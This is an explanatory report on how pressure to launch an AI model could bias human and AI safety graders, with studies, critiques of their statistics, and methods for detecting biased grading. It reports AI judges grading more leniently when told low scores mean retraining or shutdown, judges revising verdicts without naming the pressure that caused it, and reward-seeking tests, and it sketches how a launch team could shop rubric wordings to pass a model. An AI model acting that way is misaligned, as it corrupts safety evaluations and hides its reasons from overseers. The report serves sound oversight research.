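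People with an unknown audience again thought in more complex ways. Coders scored participants' writing from 1 (seeing one side of an issue) to 7 (connecting many considerations). The average was 2.05 with an unknown audience and 1.56 in the anonymous group. Complex thought is not always more accurate, and these questions had no agreed answers. But Tetlock and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident.

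Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already marked their positions. Their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants who had also marked the scale first (1.39 against 1.64 when the audience was unknown), and they seem to have concentrated on defending their positions. A manager who asks a grader to justify a recorded grade can therefore expect the grader to defend it more than reconsider it.

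Participants who scored high on social anxiety were no more likely than others to shift towards their partner, so a developer would probably struggle to use a personality test to identify the graders most open to influence.

Tetlock has said that people's shift towards an audience's views can be deliberate or entirely unconscious. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, he described "elastic-band" shifts, in which people return to their earlier views once the audience has gone.

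Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, want accuracy, and care more about how people reach a judgement than about which judgement they reach.

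Accountability can make judgement worse under other conditions. A review from the US National Academies lists experiments in which accountability made people more defensive, more committed to things they had already spent money on, and more easily distracted by barely relevant information.

When a launch manager asks a safety grader to justify every failing grade, the grader knows which verdict the manager wants, so the review meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A review by someone with no known stake in the launch would meet most of them if the grader knew about it before starting and had to explain the reasoning behind both passing and failing grades.

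### Two studies of online workers

Economists and political scientists study this kind of influence because it can bias their own experiments. Participants may guess what a researcher hopes to find and try to help, which researchers call an experimenter demand effect. Raters who want to please a client may behave similarly.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured it by creating it on purpose. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, most of them workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants completed one of 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing how much to invest, or pressing keys for ten minutes.

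Some participants read a weak message saying that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give, invest or work more than they normally would. Others read the same message with "less" in place of "more". In the strong version, the researchers wrote "You will do us a favor if you" give, invest or work more, or less, than normal. They measured influence as the gap between the "more" and "less" groups.

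With weak messages, the gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was too small to distinguish from zero. With strong messages, it averaged 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In another experiment, participants made a choice, read a strong message and then chose again. About 65% changed their choice in the direction the researchers had asked for, 30% did not change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

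de Quidt and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A participant has a natural choice, which they would make if they did not care what the researchers wanted. Moving away from it has a cost, and pleasing the researchers has a benefit. For small shifts, the model gives

shift ≈ φ × E[h] / c

where φ is how much the participant wants to please, E[h] is what they believe the researchers want (from −1, certainly less, to +1, certainly more), and c is how steeply the cost rises as they move away from their natural choice.

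The same formula can describe a grader who scores safety out of 100. Suppose φ is 4 and the grader is certain that leadership wants a high score, so E[h] is 1. A generous score for an obvious failure would be hard to defend, so c might be 4, and the grade would rise by only one point. For a half-refusal that reasonable people could score either way, c might be 0.5, and the grade would rise by eight points, or by four if the grader were only half convinced of what leadership wants. These values are invented, but they show how the same wish to please could raise borderline grades a lot while barely changing clear ones.

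In the key-pressing task, the researchers estimated that participants valued pleasing them about as much as a 20% rise in the piece rate. They say this value may depend on who is asking, for example a firm instead of a researcher. Unlike these participants, who owed the researchers nothing after the task, raters may depend on their client for next month's income.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found much less influence. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some respondents what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, respondents chose between news stories from different outlets. People usually prefer an outlet that favours their own party, and telling respondents that the researchers expected this did not strengthen the preference. Respondents who were told that the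 researchers expected people to choose outlets critical of their party were no more likely to choose those outlets.

The researchers then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the theory. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military force and by five points, a borderline result, in one on welfare. It had no detectable effect among respondents whom the survey company Qualtrics recruited.

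These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mummolo and Peterson told people about a hypothesis, which is roughly what de Quidt and colleagues did in their weak messages, and both teams found little or no response. The large shifts came when researchers asked for a favour and, in some cases, when they offered money. People seem to be influenced less by knowing what someone expects than by having a reason to provide it.

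The two teams' tasks also differed in difficulty. A person asked to give more money knows exactly how to help. In most of the political experiments, each respondent saw only one version of the material, and the hypothesis concerned the difference between versions. A respondent who wanted to help had to work out what the other group was seeing and which answer would increase the difference. A safety grader who knows that leadership wants a launch doesn't have to work this out, because every pass helps.

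Unlike the other team, Mummolo and Peterson measured changes in the gap between two groups. If knowing the hypothesis had raised everyone's answers by five points, the gap would have stayed the same and they would have reported no effect. That is harmless for a researcher who cares only about the gap, but safety tests usually have a fixed pass mark, and five extra points on every grade could put a dangerous model over it.

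Many respondents were not paying attention. About a third of those who were told nothing about the hypothesis could pick it out from a list. In the first survey, telling respondents the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points, so many people could not recall what they had read a few minutes earlier. According to *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the researcher Gaurav Sood thinks inattention is why the study found so little.

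Inattention probably explains part of the null result. If so, the result is less reassuring about raters, because their job includes reading the client's guidelines. But inattention cannot explain all of it, because de Quidt and colleagues recruited most of their participants from the same marketplace, and those participants responded to strong messages.

In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. Researchers can often conceal what they hope to find. An AI developer can conceal some of its hopes from its raters, but it will struggle to hide from its own safety staff that it wants to release its next model.

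### Professionals with a client

Online workers have little training in the tasks they do and no professional reputation at stake, so they might give in to pressure more easily than experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous several offenders were. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Both groups scored the same case files, so the side they worked for should not have affected a fair expert's scores.

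On average, the prosecution's experts gave higher risk scores than the defence's. The gap varied from file to file, and the largest was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, the average prosecution expert scores an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of defence experts do.

The experts used two scoring instruments that differ in how much judgment they require, a difference that is especially relevant to AI grading. On the Psychopathy Checklist, assessors judge traits such as lack of remorse by interpreting a person's history and manner. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the record, such as age and previous convictions. The gaps between opposing experts' scores were generally larger on the Psychopathy Checklist. Experts on opposite sides can interpret the same apology as remorse or as manipulation, but they have much less freedom in counting convictions.

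A grading standard for AI can resemble either instrument. A client's hopes can have little influence on the answer to "Does the response include a working dose?" but a great deal on the answer to "Is the response substantially harmful?" A developer could therefore limit this influence by replacing broad questions with narrow factual ones, but those may miss harm that nobody foresaw. For example, a response could pass every listed check because it contains no dose, yet still explain how to find a working dose.

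The experiment does not establish why the experts leaned towards their side. They may have hoped for more work, felt some loyalty to the lawyers, or read the file with one side's argument in mind. The experiment also compares two partisan groups with each other, so if both moved equally far from a neutral score, each moved by only half the gap between them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants estimated the value of a company, some in a role tied to the buyer and others in a role tied to the seller. The researchers compared participants' public estimates with private ones they had an incentive to make accurate. The private estimates also favoured the participants' own side, which suggests that most participants believed their biased estimates.

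This differs from Tetlock's elastic-band shifts, where people drop the convenient view once the audience has gone. Both kinds of shift probably occur. A confidential form should bring out the real grade if the grader is only pleasing an audience, but it will do little if the grader sincerely believes the grade they gave. In that case, a second grade from the same person is likely to repeat the first, and someone else would have to grade the item without knowing what the client wanted.

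### How far this carries over to AI grading

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues still list the effect of bias, conflicts of interest and organisational conditions on AI evaluators' judgements as a topic for further research. They suggest recusing evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess, but consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain.

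A developer could adapt the method of de Quidt and colleagues fairly cheaply. It could tell a random half of its graders that management hopes a model will pass and the other half that management hopes they will find every failure, then have both halves grade the same responses. The difference between the two groups' grades would put an upper limit on how much graders' existing beliefs about what management wants already influence their grades, but only if each message were strong enough to outweigh those beliefs. Safety staff who have watched three launches go ahead on schedule may not believe that management wants them to find failures, and the developer would then underestimate the influence.

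Until someone runs this test, the existing experiments have to serve, and they differ from AI grading in several ways.

Most contract raters never meet the developer's leadership, which should weaken any influence on them. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come largely from subtle cues that researchers give in person, and that online surveys remove these cues. Tetlock's subjects expected to talk with their audience, and the forensic experts worked for a particular side. Safety staff who share an office with the launch team resemble the forensic experts more than contract raters do. But influence does not require personal contact, since one written sentence asking for a favour substantially changed online workers' behaviour.

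Anonymity should also help when a rater is only trying to please an audience, though many raters are only partly anonymous. Leadership may not know who gave a grade, but the vendor that pays the rater usually does. The anonymous participants in Tetlock's experiment had no such supervisor.

Repeated employment probably pushes in the other direction. Participants in these experiments worked for minutes or days, whereas a rater may work for the same client for months and learn its taste from hundreds of corrections. In the model above, this would raise both φ and E[h]. Mechanical Turk workers also have a mild incentive to please, because they need high approval ratings to keep getting tasks, but learning a study's hypothesis did not shift their responses toward it. Long service might help some graders resist the pressure, if they have learned the written standard well or seen colleagues report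 failures without consequences.

The ambiguity of the items probably matters most, because a release decision can depend on a few borderline responses. The safety test in the earlier example had six borderline responses, and failing three would be enough to delay the launch.

Suppose a neutral grader is equally likely to pass or fail each borderline response. The table shows how the chance of a delay would change if leadership's hopes moved the grader by half the gap measured in each experiment. It assumes graders' impressions of severity follow a bell curve and the six verdicts are otherwise independent.

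| Source of the gap | Gap (standard deviations) | Fall in the chance of failing each borderline response | Chance that the launch is delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | 0 points | 66% |
| Weak messages, de Quidt and colleagues | 0.13 | 3 points | 61% |
| Strong messages, de Quidt and colleagues | 0.6 | 12 points | 42% |
| Largest gap, Murrie and colleagues | 0.85 | 16 points | 32% |

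Applying results from investment games and criminal files to chatbot responses is a stretch, so the percentages give only a rough idea of what would count as a large effect. If merely knowing what leadership hopes for works like a weak message, it would seldom change the grader's decision. Influence as strong as a direct request would often change it, but the grader would still fail more than a third of the borderline responses and would not look obviously biased.

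Because the graders share this bias, adding more of them would not remove it, and a majority vote could even make the decision worse. If three graders vote on each borderline response and a strong message influences all of them, the chance of a delay falls to about 31%, compared with 42% for a single grader. Voting removes some individual errors, including those that would have led one grader to fail a response despite the pressure.

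## Experiments on AI models used as safety graders

Developers now use other AI models, usually called judges, for much of their grading. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explains that they do so because judges are cheap, can grade on a large scale, and let a team test each new version quickly. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, reports that developers use judges to score benchmarks, classify content in live products, and stand in for people during training.

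AI judges also allow an experiment that is hard to run on people. A researcher can have a judge grade a response, add a sentence to its instructions about what depends on the verdict, and have it grade the same response again. A person would remember the first grade and might guess the purpose of the test, whereas an AI judge can grade the response again with no record of the first grade. The prompt is also normally the judge's only source of information about a launch.

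The comparison still needs care, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same item for no good reason. The nine models in *Jagged Judges* changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the researchers reran the prompt, added random characters to it, or swapped the order of two arguments.

### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges become more lenient when they know the consequences of a bad score. They fixed a set of 1,520 responses in advance, made up of clearly safe answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline ones. A borderline answer might explain which household chemicals react dangerously but leave out the warning not to mix them.

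Three judges graded every response under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgements. In the baseline condition, the researchers told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. In each of the other three, they added a short notice. One warned that low-scoring models would have to be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

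The researchers measured the effect as a verdict shift:

verdict shift = % marked unsafe with the notice − % marked unsafe without it

A negative verdict shift means that the judge became more lenient. The largest highlighted shift came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It marked 33.1% of one set of 150 borderline answers as unsafe without a notice and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment, a shift of −9.8 percentage points, or about 15 answers.

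The table shows the share of borderline answers each judge marked unsafe. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests written for testing, and WildGuard contains adversarial prompts like those real users write.

| Judge and test set | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small), HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
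| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small), WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

On HarmBench, all three notices made all three judges more lenient, by 5.9 points on average. On WildGuard the average was only 1.3 points, and the notice that produced the 9.8-point fall on HarmBench made the same judge slightly stricter. In the earlier example of a launch that depends on six borderline responses, a 5.9-point fall would reduce the chance of a delay from 66% to about 54%, and a 1.3-point fall would reduce it to about 63%.

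Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, presumably because a mistake would then affect more people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict, which the judges picked up in training. A simpler possibility is that the judges favoured whatever was good for the model being graded. This would make them lenient under all three notices, since an "unsafe" verdict always led to a bad outcome for that model: retraining, shutdown or a missed release. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the leniency was inconsistent. On WildGuard, two of the three judges became slightly stricter under the deployment notice when all four types of response are counted.

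### How well the leniency result holds up

The effect looks larger and more consistent in the paper's summary than in its full results. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each pairing of judge and notice across HarmBench and WildGuard. Averaging the figures in their appendix gives shifts of −0.3 to −2.6 points.

Their main significance test has problems too. It treats 72 comparisons (three judges, three notices, four types of response and two test sets) as independent coin tosses. The researchers count 58 in which the "unsafe" rate fell or stayed the same, but their appendix shows 56 (46 falls and 10 ties, with 16 rises), and a tie is no evidence of leniency. The falls are also concentrated on HarmBench, where the rate fell in 30 comparisons and rose in three. On WildGuard it fell in 16 and rose in 13.

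The comparisons are also not independent, because the researchers compared all three notices with a single baseline run. If that run produced a few extra "unsafe" verdicts by chance, all three notices would appear to cause leniency. Repeating the baseline would have revealed this, but each judge graded each response only once per condition. The lack of repeat runs matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers ran with some randomness.

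If a judge changes its verdict on 7% of 150 answers when nothing has changed, then by a rough calculation the "unsafe" rate will typically move by about two points between runs. Many of the 72 shifts are no bigger than that, so chance alone could explain them. The largest, a fall of 9.8 points, is hard to explain by chance alone, though chance probably contributed because it is the most extreme of 72 results. The leniency on HarmBench is probably real, since it also appears in the two judges that ran without deliberate randomness, but it is much less clear whether the leniency extends beyond HarmBench.

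The baseline also had no notice, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of extra text headed "important context". A fairer baseline would have included an equally long notice about something irrelevant.

Gupta and colleagues also claim that the bias leaves no trace in a judge's reasoning, which would be worrying if true. They searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words connected with the stakes and found none in 4,560 judgements, although their appendix lists only about 3,460. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase such as "I should give this model the benefit of the doubt". It is also odd that the search found no matches, because its terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which are ordinary words in a discussion of, say, drug production. A working search should have turned up some false positives, so perhaps the reasoning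 text was never searched. Someone would need to read a sample of the reasoning before relying on this finding.

The judges, released in 2024 and early 2025, were also old by the time the paper appeared. Guessing how their successors behave would be risky, because *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge with a newer one can make grades either stricter or more lenient.

The experiment's biggest gap as evidence about institutional pressure is that the notices described consequences for the graded model but not what anyone at the company wanted. A judge could infer that a developer would prefer to avoid a shutdown, but the experiment doesn't test whether judges made that inference.

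### Loosening the standard and rewording it

A company's leadership can also influence an AI judge through the rubric, the written standard the judge applies. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how judges respond to changes in a rubric's meaning and to changes in its wording alone. The judges read records of what AI agents had done and marked each record safe or unsafe. Four of the five judges were small, cheap models of the kind companies use for bulk grading, and the fifth was GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model.

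The researchers changed the rubric's meaning by replacing a strict version with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". The judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. The judges were legitimately following the new rubric rather than yielding to undue influence, but readers still need to know which version they used.

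To change only the wording, the researchers rewrote the rubric with different sentence structures or synonyms, or moved its exceptions into a separate section at the start. Three people checked sample rewrites for changes in meaning, and the researchers replaced any that failed. They then measured

excess flips = % of verdicts changed after rewording − % changed on an identical rerun

The rerun figure is the control that Gupta and colleagues lacked. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave different verdicts on identical prompts 5.0% of the time. When the researchers moved the exceptions to the start, about 14% of its verdicts changed, an excess of 9.1 percentage points over the rerun figure. The highest excess was 10.4 points, for Google's Gemini 3 Flash after changes to sentence structure. For GPT-5.4-mini, the excess across all the harmless rewrites was only 1.1 points, too small to distinguish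 from zero.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the small judges clearly reacted to wording, but much less than to meaning. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the standard changed, about eight times the excess from its worst cosmetic rewrite. Gemini 3 Flash changed 35.0%, more than three times its worst excess. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

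GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips, meaning its verdict changed no more often after rewording than on identical reruns. The researchers still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its flips happened on clear-cut cases after a harmless rewrite, but those flips are probably ordinary randomness.

If a judge model's grades depend even slightly on how the rubric is worded, a motivated employee can exploit that. A launch team could, for example, try five wordings with the same meaning and keep the one under which the most responses pass. The judge is not told what leadership wants, and the rubric looks as strict as before, but the team's preference has still influenced the result. This would be visible in a record of the rejected wordings but not in the final rubric alone.

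The researchers also added irrelevant details to the rubric, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee. This changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Extra text alone can therefore shift a judge's verdicts, though in these tests it shifted them in the opposite direction from the notices on HarmBench.

### Telling a judge that a superior disagrees

The closest test of how a boss's wishes affect AI models comes from accounting. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. In one case, a client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model made its own estimate, someone told it that the estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason, and asked it to reconsider. Wang tested eight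 models, three of them at more than one level of reasoning, for twelve settings in all. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were among the strongest available.

An unsupported objection from the engagement partner, who runs the audit, moved the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the partner in both directions. Its estimates after the partner objected "too low" and after the partner objected "too high" differed by about half the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's, which would be roughly $560,000 in this case. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never moved towards the client's more favourable figure, but sometimes moved away from it.

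An objection from the client's finance chief, who had an obvious interest in a lower figure, had much less effect. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered an estimate at the finance chief's request. A reviewer from another firm, with no stake in the result, moved estimates about as much as a colleague did. The models seem to have discounted opinions from people with something to gain. If AI safety graders do the same, a launch manager who openly wants a pass may have less influence than a research director who seems neutral.

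When the models revised an estimate, they usually worked out the figure again from the case file in their short written explanations and did not mention the person who had objected. This is better evidence than the keyword search that a judge's stated reasons can leave out what prompted a change. A manager who reads only the final explanation would think the judge had reached the revised figure independently.

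Repeated pressure can move judges further. *Jagged Judges* deliberately used items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The most effective first objection, a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, immediately changed about 27% of verdicts. Where the researchers knew the right answer, judges switched from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right.

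Wang suggested instructing judges to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but did not test the idea. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether earlier scores influence new ones, and tested a similar precaution, an explicit warning, on one combination of model and task. The warning did not reduce the influence.

### Changing what a model believes about leadership

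When a test simply tells a judge what leadership wants, the judge may not believe it, or may recognise the test and behave as it thinks the tester would like. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They wanted to know whether a model does what it thinks will earn a high score, even when its users or developer want something else. In this study, the grader is the automated process that scores the model being tested.

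The researchers put the belief into the model by further training, so the prompt contained no suspicious sentence for the model to react to. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and minutes of company meetings, all written as if the same false claim were true. For example, some described OpenAI's leadership as insisting on a particular style of computer code.

A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes style A and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like style A too. So the researchers trained two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader likes style A and leadership likes style B, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

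gap = rate of style A when the grader likes A and leadership likes B − rate of style A when the grader likes B and leadership likes A

If the first copy uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points and the model sides with the grader. A negative gap would mean it sides with leadership. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party every time on short programming tasks.

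A developer could adapt this to safety grading. The developer would teach one copy of a judge that leadership wants models to pass while the safety team wants every doubtful response marked as a failure, and teach another copy the reverse. Both copies would then grade the same responses under the same rubric. The difference in their pass rates would show which party's wishes influence the judge more. A difference of zero would be harder to interpret, because the judge might be ignoring both parties or giving them equal weight. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a safety judge.

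### Human graders

AI judges share some faults with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that AI models grading essays resembled untrained human raters, each with its own marked tendency to be harsh or generous. The notices used by Gupta and colleagues also affected the grading of borderline answers more than that of most others, much as forensic experts favoured their own side most on the scale that left room for judgement. This second similarity does not require a shared psychology, because a small influence of any kind will change the verdict on a response close to the line, whoever is grading it.

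Human graders and AI judges probably yield to pressure for different reasons. A human grader may worry about a contract, a bonus or a colleague's opinion, and an AI judge has none of these to lose. In some trials of Wang's experiment, the partner hinted at a promotion or the finance chief hinted at a job with the client. Neither hint made the models more willing to change their estimates, and the models often reported the job offer as a threat to their independence. A person might respond the same way, but could also want the job. Wang did not run the experiment on people, and earlier studies of human auditors give mixed results on career incentives.

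The size of the effects does not carry over to people either. A six-point shift in an AI judge's verdicts cannot be used to estimate how much a launch date would sway a safety team, and finding no shift would not show that the team is unbiased. The results are more directly relevant where AI judges have replaced human raters. A single judge may grade every response in a safety test, so any leniency would bias the whole test. Using several judges from different companies would help with reactions to wording, because Weng and colleagues found that different models mostly changed their verdicts on different items. It would not help if all the judges were biased in the same direction.

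## Detecting influence in grading records

An investigator who suspects influence at a developer will usually arrive after the grading has finished and have to work from the logs. Graders often disagree for innocent reasons, such as vague guidelines or tiredness, so disagreement alone proves little. If there was influence, grades should lean towards what leadership wanted, and lean further among graders who knew what that was. An investigator can look for this pattern in four ways, which differ mainly in what they use as a proxy for the grades that uninfluenced graders would have given.

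### The same answers, graded twice

Suppose 400 borderline answers each have two grades, one from a grader who knew that leadership hoped to launch in May and one from a grader who did not. The uninformed graders called 120 answers unsafe, and the informed graders called 92 unsafe.

| | Informed grader: unsafe | Informed grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed grader: unsafe | 76 | 44 | 120 |
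| Uninformed grader: safe | 16 | 264 | 280 |
| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

The unsafe rate is 30% among uninformed graders and 23% among informed ones, a shift of 7 percentage points. (The verdict shift that Gupta and colleagues measured in AI judges is the same subtraction.)

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, checks whether chance could explain the shift. It uses only the 60 answers on which the two graders disagreed. If knowing about the launch made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the investigator would expect about 30 in each direction. The test divides the actual imbalance by the typical imbalance from that many coin tosses:

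(44 − 16) / √(44 + 16) = 28 / √60 ≈ 3.6

Sixty coin tosses typically produce an imbalance of about 7.7, and the imbalance here is 28, or 3.6 times as large. Chance would produce one at least this large about three times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

The 7-point shift measures how large the influence is, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The statistic does not measure this, because with 4,000 answers and the same rate of disagreement, a shift of only about 2 points would also give a statistic of 3.6.

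The test also can't identify which verdicts changed. The informed graders were stricter on 16 answers, so ordinary disagreement probably accounts for a similar number of the 44 on which they were more lenient. Knowledge of the launch may have changed the remaining 28 or so, but nothing in the log distinguishes them from the rest.

All of this assumes that the two groups differed only in what they knew. Random assignment makes that likely, but graders in ordinary logs were seldom assigned at random. Those who knew about a launch may also have been more senior, or more lenient to begin with.

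*BAIT* (2026) shows how far two people can differ with no pressure on either. Two annotators read 50 news articles and marked those likely to trigger certain cognitive biases. One marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, which the researchers attributed to different thresholds. The published agreement score implies that the two disagreed on 13 articles and that the same annotator marked the bias in all 13. McNemar's statistic for that split is 13 / √13, or about 3.6.

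The test can show that two sets of grades differ, but it takes many graders to establish why. Suppose individual graders' unsafe rates typically lie about 5 points from the average. Two graders picked at random will then typically differ by about 7 points, as much as the shift in the example, while the averages of two groups of 20 will typically differ by only 1.6 points. But the investigator will underestimate the influence if some supposedly uninformed graders had heard about the launch.

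### What agreement statistics miss

A quality manager looking at the same 400 answers would probably calculate agreement instead. The two graders agreed on 340 answers, or 85%. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar agreement statistic, adjusts this for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who called 30% and 23% of answers unsafe would agree about 61% of the time by chance. Correcting their actual agreement for chance gives a kappa of 0.62. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) note in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that researchers traditionally call a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so a manager might well accept the result without investigating further.

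If the 60 disagreements had split evenly, 30 in each direction, so that knowing about the launch made no difference, kappa would be 0.61. Kappa depends heavily on the number of disagreements and very little on their direction.

McNemar's test also fails if every grader knows about the launch, because their shared bias cancels out and their disagreements split about evenly. Thomas and colleagues give an example from education in which annotators who take "student engagement" to mean raising hands can agree almost perfectly while missing every student who is engaged but quiet.

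Researchers know about this problem and often use agreement anyway. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the interviewees who managed annotators tried to reach high agreement, partly because they felt others would not accept their data without it. Several acknowledged that high agreement did not make the labels correct.

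An investigator can detect a bias that all graders share only by comparing their grades with something the bias has not affected, such as grades from an earlier period, a set of answers whose correct grades are known, or the expected distribution of scores.

### Before and after an announcement

Suppose leadership tells its in-house graders on 1 March that it wants to launch in May. Their unsafe rate was 30% in February and is 24% in March. A pool of contractors who grade similar answers, and did not hear the announcement, goes from 28% to 26%. The estimated effect of the announcement is

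(24 − 30) − (26 − 28) = −4 percentage points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It uses the contractors' 2-point fall to estimate the effect of whatever changed for everyone, such as an improvement in the model. Because the calculation uses only the changes, it doesn't matter if the contractors are always a little stricter or more lenient than the in-house graders. The estimate does assume that both pools' results would have changed by the same amount without the announcement. An investigator can check whether they moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it may still not have held in March.

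The usual problem is that something else changes in one pool at the same time. A developer preparing for a launch may revise its guidelines or send the hardest answers to its own staff. If guidelines change as often as TransPerfect's, an investigator would struggle to find a month when the announcement was the only change. The grades can also cause the announcement, since leadership may announce a launch because the latest grades look good.

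If rumours had led in-house graders to guess the launch date by February, their "before" grades would already contain some of the influence, and the estimate would be too small. A developer could at least keep the material from changing by giving both pools the same mix of old answers in both months.

### Answers whose correct grade is known

Developers often slip answers of known quality into graders' queues to catch careless work. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, describes two checks on its human annotators. Annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks were removed from the task, and others redid their work. A more experienced team also graded a random set of 210 answers, and the ordinary annotators matched its grades 91% of the time on average.

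Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a grader is careless or lenient. Suppose a grader marks 200 planted answers, half of them unsafe, and gets 18 wrong, for an accuracy of 91%. Nine errors in each direction would suggest carelessness, while passing 16 unsafe answers and failing only two safe ones would suggest leniency. If the errors were evenly split in a quiet month but skewed toward leniency in launch week, influence would become a serious possibility.

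This approach depends on the reference grades being right and on the planted answers resembling the rest of the queue. The second condition is probably harder to meet. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that unrepresentative reference items will systematically miss problems. Influence should act most strongly on borderline answers, whose correct grades are also the hardest to establish. A developer that plants only clear-cut answers may therefore find its graders highly accurate up to the launch, even if pressure has changed how they grade borderline answers.

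Choosing planted answers at random, as in *Play Favorites*, avoids this. But if the experienced team works for the same developer and has the same hopes, its reference grades will contain the same bias. It would be safer for those grades to come from people with no stake in the launch, and to be set before anyone has chosen a launch date. The developer would also have to replace the planted answers regularly, because graders who learn to recognise them can grade them strictly and everything else leniently.

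### Too many grades just above the pass mark

When graders push borderline cases over a cutoff, too few grades fall just below it and too many just above. The best-known example comes from New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to finish high school. For years, teachers at the students' own schools marked them. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million of these exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the important pass marks were 55 and 65.

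The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out scores close to a pass mark. They used the curve to estimate how many exams would have received those scores if nobody had interfered. The shortfall below each pass mark was about as large as the excess at or just above it, as expected if teachers were moving exams across the mark. The researchers estimate that teachers inflated about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or 6% of all the exams. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the history exam.

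The method assumes that, without interference, the distribution of scores would be smooth around the pass mark. This was reasonable in New York because only the graders had the charts that converted marks into final scores, so students could not aim for exactly 65. AI developers, however, can keep adjusting a model until it barely passes a safety test, so an excess of models just above the pass mark would be weak evidence of lenient grading.

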